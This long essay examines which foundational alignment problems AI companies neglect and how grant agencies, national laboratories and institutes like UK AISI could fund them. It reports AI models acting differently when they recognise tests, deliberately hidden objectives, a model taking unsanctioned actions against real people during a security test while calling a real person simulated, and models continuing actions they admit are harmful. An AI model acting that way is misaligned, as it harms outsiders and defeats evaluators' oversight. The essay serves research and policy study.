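# Public science agencies and national laboratories in foundational alignment research

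## What foundational alignment research is and which public bodies could pay for it

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations it was never trained or tested on. Foundational alignment research covers the definitions, theories, instruments and measurements involved in this task. For example, researchers study how anyone could tell what goal a model has learned. An answer would apply to every company's models, whereas a company that stops its chatbot from flattering users has fixed one product.

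Much of this research takes place inside the companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments also have research bodies, some more than a century old. Policymakers first need to settle which basic problems the companies leave aside, for instance because the harm from an unsolved problem would fall mostly on other people. They then need to settle which kind of public body could work well on those problems, many of which may take five years or more to yield usable results.

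### How developers train a model

A modern language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn an input text into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of such a model into stages, two of which matter most for alignment. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the network makes a poor prediction, typically of the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

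Post-training shapes how the model behaves. Developers can give the model examples of good answers to imitate. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some scores reflect human raters' preferences, and others come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

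Developers write a scoring rule to stand in for the intended goal rather than writing the goal itself into the system, and the rule is sometimes a poor substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. Raters can reward only what they can judge, so researchers in a branch of the field called scalable oversight look for methods that let people judge work too difficult for them to check directly.

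Training can also go wrong when the scoring rule is right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the program still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same rewards throughout training, so the training scores could not have shown which one the program had learned to do.

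Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. But the experimenters already knew which feature to vary, and the developer of a general-purpose assistant usually does not. In another game, they trained a program to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues could offer only a general expectation that a program will tend to learn whichever substitute goal is easier to learn. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British science ministry, treats the question as open. *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, calls for work on how the training process and a network's built-in tendencies shape its behaviour in new settings.

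Today's language models are very different from small game-playing programs, but it is also hard to predict what they will carry over from training. Several groups found in 2025 that a model trained on one narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, could begin to deceive or give harmful advice in unrelated settings. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behavior also spreads. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution, and compared it with a model trained without those conversations but with the same amount of computing. The altered model did better on 44 of 53 tests that others had built independently of the training data, and significantly worse on 3. When the added conversations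 dealt only with health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

This is good evidence against the view that developers must train for every situation separately. But developers cannot use it to predict whether good conduct will carry over to a particular new setting, and Jagadeesh and colleagues write that isolating the causes needs further work. Even specialist testers misjudge this. After agents in a July 2026 security test tried to manipulate people outside the test, Cyber Daily quoted UK AISI as saying that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against such conduct.

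### Interpretability, agent theory and evaluation science

Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations, such as the calculation a network performs when it gets a sum right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network had learned to represent the numbers as waves and combine those, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. Researchers recognised the network's method, which is based on the Fourier transform, only in retrospect.

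With large models, the difficulty starts earlier, because nobody knows what the working parts are. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse dictionary learning to find recurring patterns of activity across many neurons, and they treat each pattern as one "feature". The features they find depend on the text they use. Chat transcripts yield a good feature for refusing a harmful request, but pretraining text generally doesn't. Sharkey and colleagues add that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. They also point out that confused concepts can still be useful in practice, which may be one reason why a team with a product to ship can put off defining a feature.

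Agent theory is the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals. One of its questions is whether a system that could rewrite its own goals would keep them. An influential argument holds that it would, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics and found the condition on which it depends. In one of their examples, a chess program receives a score between 0 and 1 at each step and comes upon a bug that lets it replace its goal with the instruction "always return 1". The program values a future by the discounted sum

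u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where u is the score at each step and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. This sum can never exceed 1/(1 − γ).

If the program rates future steps by whatever goal it will hold at the time, it will make the rewrite, because every later step will then score 1, the maximum. If it rates them by its current goal, it will leave that goal alone, because the rewrite leads to a future in which nothing is trying to win at chess. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the power to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goal. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, among the learning methods that lack this foresight.

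Researchers dispute how well such theory describes real machines. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) observes that the standard models put the agent outside its environment, like a person playing a video game, whereas a real system is part of the world it acts on. It is too small to hold a complete model of that world, and because its own choice is a fact about the world, it is hard to define what would happen if it chose differently. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that such failures occur in a variant of AIXI, a well-known idealised agent.

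*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the more radical objection that no objective measurement can establish that a system has a goal, because any such measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. The definition that Langosco and colleagues used for their game players is open to this objection. It counts a program as goal-directed when its behaviour is more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of arbitrary fixed rules, and the researcher has to choose both mixtures in advance. The objection seems right about the measurement, but a model that fits well can still predict where the program will run when someone moves the coin. *General agents contain world models* (2025) instead defines an agent by competence alone. The agent is a rule that takes a history and an assigned goal and returns an action, and its success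 rate may fall only a limited amount below that of the best possible agent for goals up to a set level of complexity.

The third strand, evaluation science, studies what tests of AI systems measure, how precisely they measure it, and what conclusions the results support. One question is how much a score of 90% on a test of harmlessness reveals about the harm a model will do. Height can be measured directly, but, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, an ability is a theoretical quantity that researchers can only estimate through indicators. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 published benchmarks, the standard test sets of the field. Only about 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical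 tests when they compared results. Benchmarks for alignment often aimed at concepts with no agreed definition, such as harmlessness. These figures rest on judgement, and pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, but the figures would have to be very far off to change the conclusion that many benchmarks lack evidence of validity.

A model may also behave differently when it notices that it is being tested, whereas a person's height stays the same when they notice the tape measure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each company's family did best. The study measured only whether models could tell the difference when asked, not whether they would notice it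 unprompted and act on it. The measurement also had a flaw, since about 11% of the variation in the models' verdicts on real conversations came from which model had written the transcript.

Some of this research has already affected safety decisions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, because the model remarked too often that it was being tested. In the same paper, a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from real ones in every case. This work applies interpretability to evaluation, and the strands of alignment research often overlap in this way.

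### Five kinds of public research body

A grant agency, such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), largely lets researchers choose which problems to work on. NSF's *Super Intelligence* page, named after the term a September 2026 executive order prescribed for AI, states that the agency accomplishes its mission by funding proposals from scientists, engineers and educators. The agency announces broad themes, outside experts review the proposals, and officials make the awards. University staff and their students then do the research. A grant commonly lasts three to five years, after which the researcher has to compete again.

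Measurement institutes, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory in Britain, employ their own scientists. Laws and government requests set their duties, and within those duties the staff decide what needs measuring and how, usually after consulting industry. Legislatures or ministries renew the budget every year or every few years, but the institute and many of its posts are permanent, so its scientists can pursue work that takes decades. For example, Bryan Kibble of the National Physical Laboratory proposed a new kind of balance in 1975, and it became one of the instruments used for the 2019 redefinition of the kilogram.

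A national laboratory is also permanent, and built around equipment too large for a university, such as a supercomputer or a particle accelerator. The sponsoring ministry sets the missions and funds programmes within them, while the laboratory's scientists propose and carry out the projects, often alongside visiting researchers who use the machines. In the United States, universities and companies manage most of the Department of Energy's laboratories under multi-year contracts. Congress approves the laboratories' funding each year, so a project can lose its funding even if the laboratory continues.

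The fourth kind lets one person choose the problem. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in the United States, or the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in Britain, a programme director joins for a fixed term, usually three to five years, with an idea of what should become possible in that time. The director designs a programme, picks teams from universities and companies, and can drop any that make no progress. The agency has no laboratories to keep busy. Funding ends with the programme, and the next director can pursue something else.

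A research institute inside a ministry, such as UK AISI, is closest to political decisions. Ministers set its purpose, its leaders turn that into a research agenda, and its own staff do much of the work. Its funding lasts as long as the government's spending plan and the minister's interest. Unless a law protects the institute, a later government can change its purpose or close it without the legislature's approval.

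Some public bodies are of more than one kind. UK AISI also funds outside researchers, as a grant agency does. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposals. Applicants have less freedom than under the NSF's model, because every project must address one of two challenges in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Within those limits, researchers may propose questions that the institute has not listed.

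## Which alignment problems companies leave aside

Economists have argued since the 1950s that private firms spend too little on basic research. Richard Nelson, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), pointed out that nobody can tell in advance where a basic result will prove useful. A firm that funds basic research may find that the results are most useful in industries it does not serve, and it may wait many years before they have any use at all. Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), added that knowledge is hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to pay for it.

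An example with invented numbers gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Suppose a research project costs $10m and has a 5% chance of producing $1bn of benefit to society in five years. Its value today to whoever pays for it is

V = s × p × B / (1 + r)ᵗ

where p is the chance of success, B the benefit, t the number of years, s the share of the benefit that the payer captures or counts, and r the rate at which the payer discounts later results. A firm that captures 10% and discounts at 30% a year values the project at about $1.3m and turns it down. A public funder that counts the whole benefit and discounts at 3% values it at about $43m, more than four times the cost.

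The firm would reject the project mainly because it captures such a small share of the benefits. If it captured all of them and still discounted at 30%, the project would be worth $13.5m to it and would go ahead. With a 10% share and a 3% discount rate, the project would be worth only $4.3m. But if the result took ten years instead of five, the 30% discount rate alone would stop the project, because even a firm that captured all the benefits would value it at $3.6m.

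Companies may capture an especially small share of the benefit from alignment research. Part of that benefit is preventing harm to people who are not the company's customers, and the company gains from this only to the extent that the harm would have made it legally liable or damaged its reputation.

AI companies arguably need alignment to have a product at all, because customers want a model that does what they mean. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots much more useful. Nelson expected firms with a broad range of products to fund more basic research than others, and few products have a broader range of uses than a general-purpose model. The economic argument therefore implies that companies will neglect the parts of alignment whose benefits come late or go mainly to others, rather than alignment as a whole.

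### What the companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) compared this kind of prediction with the companies' publications. The three researchers, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), collected 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers were about making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. The researchers included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there, and put each paper in one category.

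| Area | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, including where people struggle to judge the output | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model from its internal computations | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 |
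| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce a system's tendency to gather resources and influence | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find ways of building AI that give stronger grounds for expecting safety | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models with a deliberate flaw in order to study it | 1 |
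| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage a misaligned model can do | 0 |

The two largest areas account for 50 of the 80 papers. Because companies keep some research secret, Delaney and colleagues also considered how each area would affect a company's reputation, its regulatory compliance and the usefulness of its products. Human feedback helps with all three. Within that area, they still expected companies to favour techniques that already work over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Debate is one of the main proposals for scalable oversight, so a well-funded area can still contain a neglected problem.

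Three researchers found few or no papers in three areas that companies had little reason to enter. One was model organisms, a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to species such as mice and flies. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public and strengthen the case for regulation. It also creates a record that the company knew of the danger, which could count against it in a negligence suit. The second area was multi-agent safety, where it is hard to say who is at fault when systems from several developers interact badly. The third, safety by design, offers only distant rewards and may require an alternative to deep learning that even universities have barely explored. Two of the three researchers went on to write *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, which calls on governments and philanthropists to fill those gaps.

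The counts are rough. IAPS first counted 61 papers, then raised the total to 80 after finding errors in its code. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the review, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind called the data "fairly noisy" and estimated that the search had missed about half of his company's interpretability output. Delaney replied that the missing papers were not linked on the company's website and had none of the search keywords in their titles. The search also included Anthropic's short research updates, which Anthropic's website calls papers, but no comparable blog posts from Google DeepMind.

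These faults distort the low counts more than the high ones. Interpretability would stay near the top with a few more papers, but a search by title can make an area look empty when its researchers use other words. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that this happened with multi-agent safety, where Google DeepMind had built a set of test scenarios called Melting Pot. Still, the same three areas stood out before and after the correction, and the reasoning about incentives does not depend on the exact numbers. A gap alone does not justify spending public money, however, and Delaney and colleagues did not assess how promising each area was or which institutions could work on it well.

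In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-stakes uses and problems of systems already on the market, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. None covered addiction to chatbots or emotional attachment to them.

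The universities did only slightly better, at 6%, so commercial motives cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also point to access to data, since the companies hold the records of how people use their systems and where the systems fail, while outside researchers work from press reports and whatever chat logs become public. Still, the details fit the economic argument. The companies published 24 papers on hallucinations, coding errors and similar inaccuracies, which annoy paying customers, and the universities published 28, although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. The companies published 8 papers on misinformation, which mostly harms other people, and the universities published 53. These are small numbers from a keyword search, and I would not rely on any one of them.

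Strauss and colleagues complain that companies concentrate on alignment, while Delaney and colleagues worry that companies neglect some alignment problems. These complaints are compatible because Strauss and colleagues use "alignment" to mean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from feedback, which is roughly the work in the largest category of the IAPS review.

Companies have since started working on some of these problems. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for UK AISI and became its chief scientist, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that no developer had control measures in place when the institute began to study them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed control monitors. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would adopt control if outsiders first showed that it was promising.

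Anthropic has also continued to work on model organisms, despite weak incentives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to discover it, and three succeeded. Companies have less to gain from safety by design while deep learning keeps producing better products.

### Interpretability: when is an explanation correct?

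Companies do not neglect interpretability as a whole. Anthropic wrote most of the papers counted by Delaney and colleagues, who wondered whether this reflected the company's history and values more than any general commercial incentive. Much of the work produces tools for finding structure inside large models. Users of these tools also need to know whether the resulting explanation is correct and whether a different one would fit equally well.

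A common test is to copy activity from one run of a network into another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher believes it adds the first two, stores the result and then adds the third. She runs it on 1, 2 and 3, and again on 4, 5 and 6. She then copies the activity that supposedly stores the partial sum, 9, from the second run into the first. If she is right, the network should now answer 12, which is 9 plus the 3 from the first run.

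To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, a researcher has to decide which pattern of activity represents each intermediate value, such as a partial sum, and that decision can determine the result. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any translation between activity and meaning, however complicated, then under reasonable assumptions every network matches every algorithm. They found perfect matches to an algorithm for a language task even in models with random weights, which could not perform the task. Researchers usually avoid this problem by allowing only simple, linear translations, but no theory guarantees that a network stores its information that way.

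A network's behaviour may also have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. This is harmless in a toy network, but if two explanations of a frontier model pass the same tests and only one involves deceiving the user, a developer cannot rely on the other to show that the model is safe.

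Both of these papers came from university researchers. Delaney and colleagues had suggested that universities are well suited to interpretability research because much of it doesn't need the largest models. By contrast, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure practical progress. That is a sensible choice for people who expect very capable systems soon, but it leaves the question of correctness more to others.

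### Agent theory: trusting a more capable successor

The self-modifying agent that Everitt and colleagues described keeps its goal only if it predicts the effects of changing itself. Such prediction is hard when the agent builds a successor more capable than itself, because if it could predict everything the successor would do, it would have little need for the successor.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) gave this problem a precise form. They describe an agent that acts only when it can prove, in a mathematical system T, that the action is safe. The agent considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. It cannot examine each of the successor's future actions, so it needs the general principle that any action T proves safe really is safe.

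A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this step. Write P for the statement "this action is safe" and □P for "T proves P". The theorem says:

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

T can therefore prove the principle for a particular action only if it can prove directly that the action is safe, which is the check the principle was meant to make unnecessary. The agent could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own, but that successor would face the same restriction, so each generation would have to reason in a weaker system than the one before.

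Later work found partial ways around the obstacle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) constructs a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own future beliefs. But the reasoner is far too slow to use in practice, and the theory covers trustworthy beliefs without yet explaining how to choose safe actions.

This work may still matter for language models, even though they act without waiting for a proof and the proof-based agent describes them poorly. Developers already use one model to grade or supervise another, sometimes a more capable one, and they have no general account of when such trust is justified.

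Google DeepMind has researchers who work on agent theory. They published *Discovering Agents* (2022), on how to recognise an agent from the causes of its behaviour, and *General agents contain world models*, but these papers address questions close to the successor problem, not the problem itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, did most of the work on that problem. Delaney and colleagues note that the institute has moved away from the area because it grew "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. The loss of its main sponsor makes the field more neglected, which is a reason for public funding, but the people who knew the field best thought it too slow. Their objection was chiefly about the time available, so whether a public funder should support the work depends on how soon it expects the systems that the theory is about.

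### Evaluation science: models that recognise tests

Companies have strong reasons to test their models, but also reasons to prefer tests their models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommended public or philanthropic support for evaluations, regardless of how much companies spend on them. They argued that paying an outside firm solves only part of the problem, because a company may choose the firm with the easier tests.

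When a model recognises that it is being tested, the results are hard to interpret even if the tester is honest. Li and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. These figures are lower limits on how often the model recognised a test, since it may do so without mentioning it.

UK AISI encountered this problem when it investigated its own security test of July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model had described a real person as a simulated part of the exercise. UK AISI presented its own inquiry in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), and Järviniemi, Souly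 and colleagues give the full results in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

The researchers replayed the serious run in a simulation with no internet connection. Before the model resumed its task, they edited the summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that continuing would cause harm and was out of bounds. But while working on the task, it continued in every sample, even with all 16 edits. It usually stopped once the researchers added an explicit instruction to stop, but still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

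Six of the seven models compared often continued in situations where, when asked directly, they said that continuing would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. With either wording, a questionnaire about a model's values would have missed much of the problem.

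Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated security exercises and ran eight models through them. Among Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 reached the last and most serious stage of misconduct in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached it in 32%.

Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot confidently credit this large improvement to better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models did so far more often, and they may have behaved well because they knew their alignment was being tested.

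A test could also overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its score of 32% hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such misconduct as important evidence. Mythos 5, after all, had called a real person simulated for poor reasons. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave on this question, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the person was simulated.

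Evaluators can't correct for all this with a single measure of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models, in which only 1 of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was statistically significant. Researchers also disagree about how much awareness changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. In the transcripts that Järviniemi and colleagues read manually, however, Opus 5.5 generally held back once it suspected an alignment test.

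A more direct approach is to change the model's internal activity. Researchers trained an experimental model to behave differently when tested, and changing its internal activity made it act during a test as it did with real users. Outsiders can do this only if they have the model's weights. The approach also would not solve another problem UK AISI has raised, that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of success.

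Companies are also working on the problem. Anthropic published its analysis of the incident on the same day as UK AISI, and the two shared findings as they worked. The public institute added a comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models based on access to their full written reasoning, which rival companies have good reason not to give each other.

### How narrow is company research?

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that safety efforts inside AI companies "tend to fall within a fairly narrow space of available strategies". He attributes this to companies concentrating on what they can do better than anyone else, to their researchers' shared cultural preferences, and to some groupthink. He includes himself in this. When he left Google DeepMind, he thought that most of the safety research he would have wanted to do belonged inside a company, a view he now calls "a bad take".

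His testimony deserves weight because he changed his mind after seeing the alternative, but he also has a stake in the answer, since he is leaving UK AISI to start an alignment research nonprofit. He does not list the strategies that companies overlook, and the examples of model organisms and agent theory show that companies work on more than a summary of their main programmes would suggest. The concentration of papers in the IAPS review supports his view, though the review covers the period before August 2024.

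Some company researchers are at least as worried as Irving. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the leading companies were behaving irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger was talking about whether the work is sufficient, and a company could pursue many approaches and still lack a plan. But his admission makes Irving's point more pressing, because other approaches are more worth trying when the existing ones are not clearly on track.

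Irving accepts that companies remain the best place for research that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the newest models' internals. Most work on correct explanations or trustworthy successors needs neither, so a university group with a modest grant could start on it now. Groups studying how frontier models recognise when they are being tested, or the harm deployed systems cause, would need the companies' cooperation as well as money.

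## The National Science Foundation: university grants and shared research tools

The National Science Foundation pays for basic research at American universities in most fields outside medicine. It funded university research on AI safety mainly through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. It can also pay for tools that many groups share, such as a computing service for studying the internal workings of large language models.

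### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023, NSF invited universities and non-profit organisations to propose research on making learning-enabled systems safe. These are systems with a machine-learning component, such as a car that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. The call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, with about $10m available for each. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5m over four.

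The terms allowed alignment research. NSF wanted to prevent failures such as "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes well the CoinRun program that dodged every obstacle and ignored the coin. NSF also invited work on interpreting the internal logic of trained models. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers and research that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate.

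Applicants had to define safety for their whole system, either mathematically or in a way that experiments could check. They also had to list the assumptions about the environment on which that safety depended, propose a technique for measuring how fully the system met the definition, and explain how they would validate the technique. Proposals for the larger grants also had to include plans for experiments on an actual system, or NSF would return them without review. NSF would consider the programme successful if future developers could explain in ordinary language why a system was safe to use in unpredictable environments and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. Engineers call such a structured argument a safety case.

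These conditions are much easier to meet for some systems than for others. A drone researcher can define safety as never hitting the ceiling, assume that gusts stay below a certain speed, and fly a real drone to check. Research on honesty in chatbots has to start with a definition of honesty, and working that out may take the whole grant.

### What the first grants paid for

NSF (2023) announced the first awards on 31 October 2023, which totalled $10.9m for 11 projects, or about $1m each. The table groups the projects by subject, based on NSF's published summaries.

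| Subject | Projects | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous systems | 7 | Princeton; Virginia Tech and Berkeley; Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania and Berkeley; Illinois and South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska and Augusta |
| Machine-learning methods not tied to one kind of system | 2 | Wisconsin-Madison; Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |

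A few of the projects could go in a different row. The Michigan group, for example, works on reinforcement learning with safety guarantees, which overlaps with control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine in a desired state. Robots and control account for about two thirds of the projects regardless of how these few are classified.

Both generative AI projects concern alignment. The Harvard group set out to develop mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT "will not stray from their intended behavior". The UCLA and Illinois group planned algorithms to check and enforce constraints on systems that generate their output step by step, partly to align them with human values. If all the awards were the same size, these two projects together received about $2m. None of the 11 summaries mentions interpretability, although the call had invited it.

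The mix of projects reflects who won grants. In February 2025 Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, organised a workshop for the programme's researchers. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of them came from control theory, formal methods (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) or cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machinery. People in these fields have worked on safety guarantees for decades and already had the definitions and test equipment that NSF's conditions required.

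It is uncertain how much of their work will carry over to language models. The workshop's participants noted that formal verification has trouble with very large systems and often cannot handle "semantic properties", meaning properties that depend on what an output means. Most questions in alignment are semantic, such as whether an answer is misleading, while a question like whether a drone stays below three metres concerns a single number. Methods for monitoring a system while it runs, or for measuring how uncertain its predictions are, seem more likely to transfer because they do not need a complete specification.

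### An example: a robot that learns from slipping

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania received one of the smaller grants. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) details their project, which treats safety as a cycle of designing a system, using it, and improving the design. They planned to test their methods on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise with unpredictable terrain and weather.

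The cycle starts with training before the robot goes into the field. The researchers try to cover the "known unknowns", the problems they can foresee. One method is to vary the training environment at random, and another is adversarial training, which concentrates on the worst case they expect. If θ stands for the settings of the robot's controller, e for an environment and L for the chance of a fall, training on random environments looks for the θ that minimises the average,

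E[L(θ, e)],

whereas adversarial training looks for the θ that minimises the worst case,

max L(θ, e) over all the environments e considered.

The two methods can choose different controllers. Suppose 95% of the ground is dry and 5% is wet. Controller A never falls on dry ground but falls 20% of the time on wet ground. Controller B falls 2% of the time on dry ground and 4% on wet. A falls less often on average (1% against 2.1%), but B has the better worst case (4% against 20%). A rescue team may well prefer B, although B is protected only against environments that somebody thought to include.

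In the field, the robot will meet "unknown unknowns". The researchers want it to recognise when conditions are unlike anything in its training, then balance staying safe against finding out more. They use the new data in the next round of training. Matni told Mallon, "I'm okay with losing a few robots," if the losses eventually lead to a robot that succeeds in that environment.

The most novel part of the project may be its attempt to measure which data teaches the most about safety. A robot learns far more about slipping from one second on a patch of oil than from an hour on flat ground. Matni said no quantitative theory yet distinguished such "safety-rich" data from the rest. Alignment researchers could use such a theory too, because the CoinRun experimenters could pick out the few levels that corrected their program only by already knowing its flaw.

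The method would be harder to apply to language models, however, because learning from failures works only when people can detect the failures and tolerate the damage. When a robot slips and falls, its designers can see the failure, repair the robot and use the data. A language model that deceives its user may leave no sign of it, and a model that recognises a test may misbehave only when it is not being tested.

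### The donors, the second round and the end of the programme

NSF ran the programme with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that Open Philanthropy advised on its giving. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned $20m, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

The donors helped set the programme's goals, but NSF alone decided who received the money. Under NSF's rules, donors could observe the review process and read unattributed reviews. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. This protected the independence of the reviews. It also meant that a donor worried about advanced AI helped pay for a group of projects mostly about robots and vehicles, and could not shift the balance once the proposals had arrived.

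The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* confirms that the programme selected a second group of researchers in 2024, after the first in 2023. One of the later projects is listed on CPS-VO, a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes a three-year award, from October 2024 to September 2027, that draws on control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods. This award is similar to the seven in the first row of the table, but it may not be typical of the second group.

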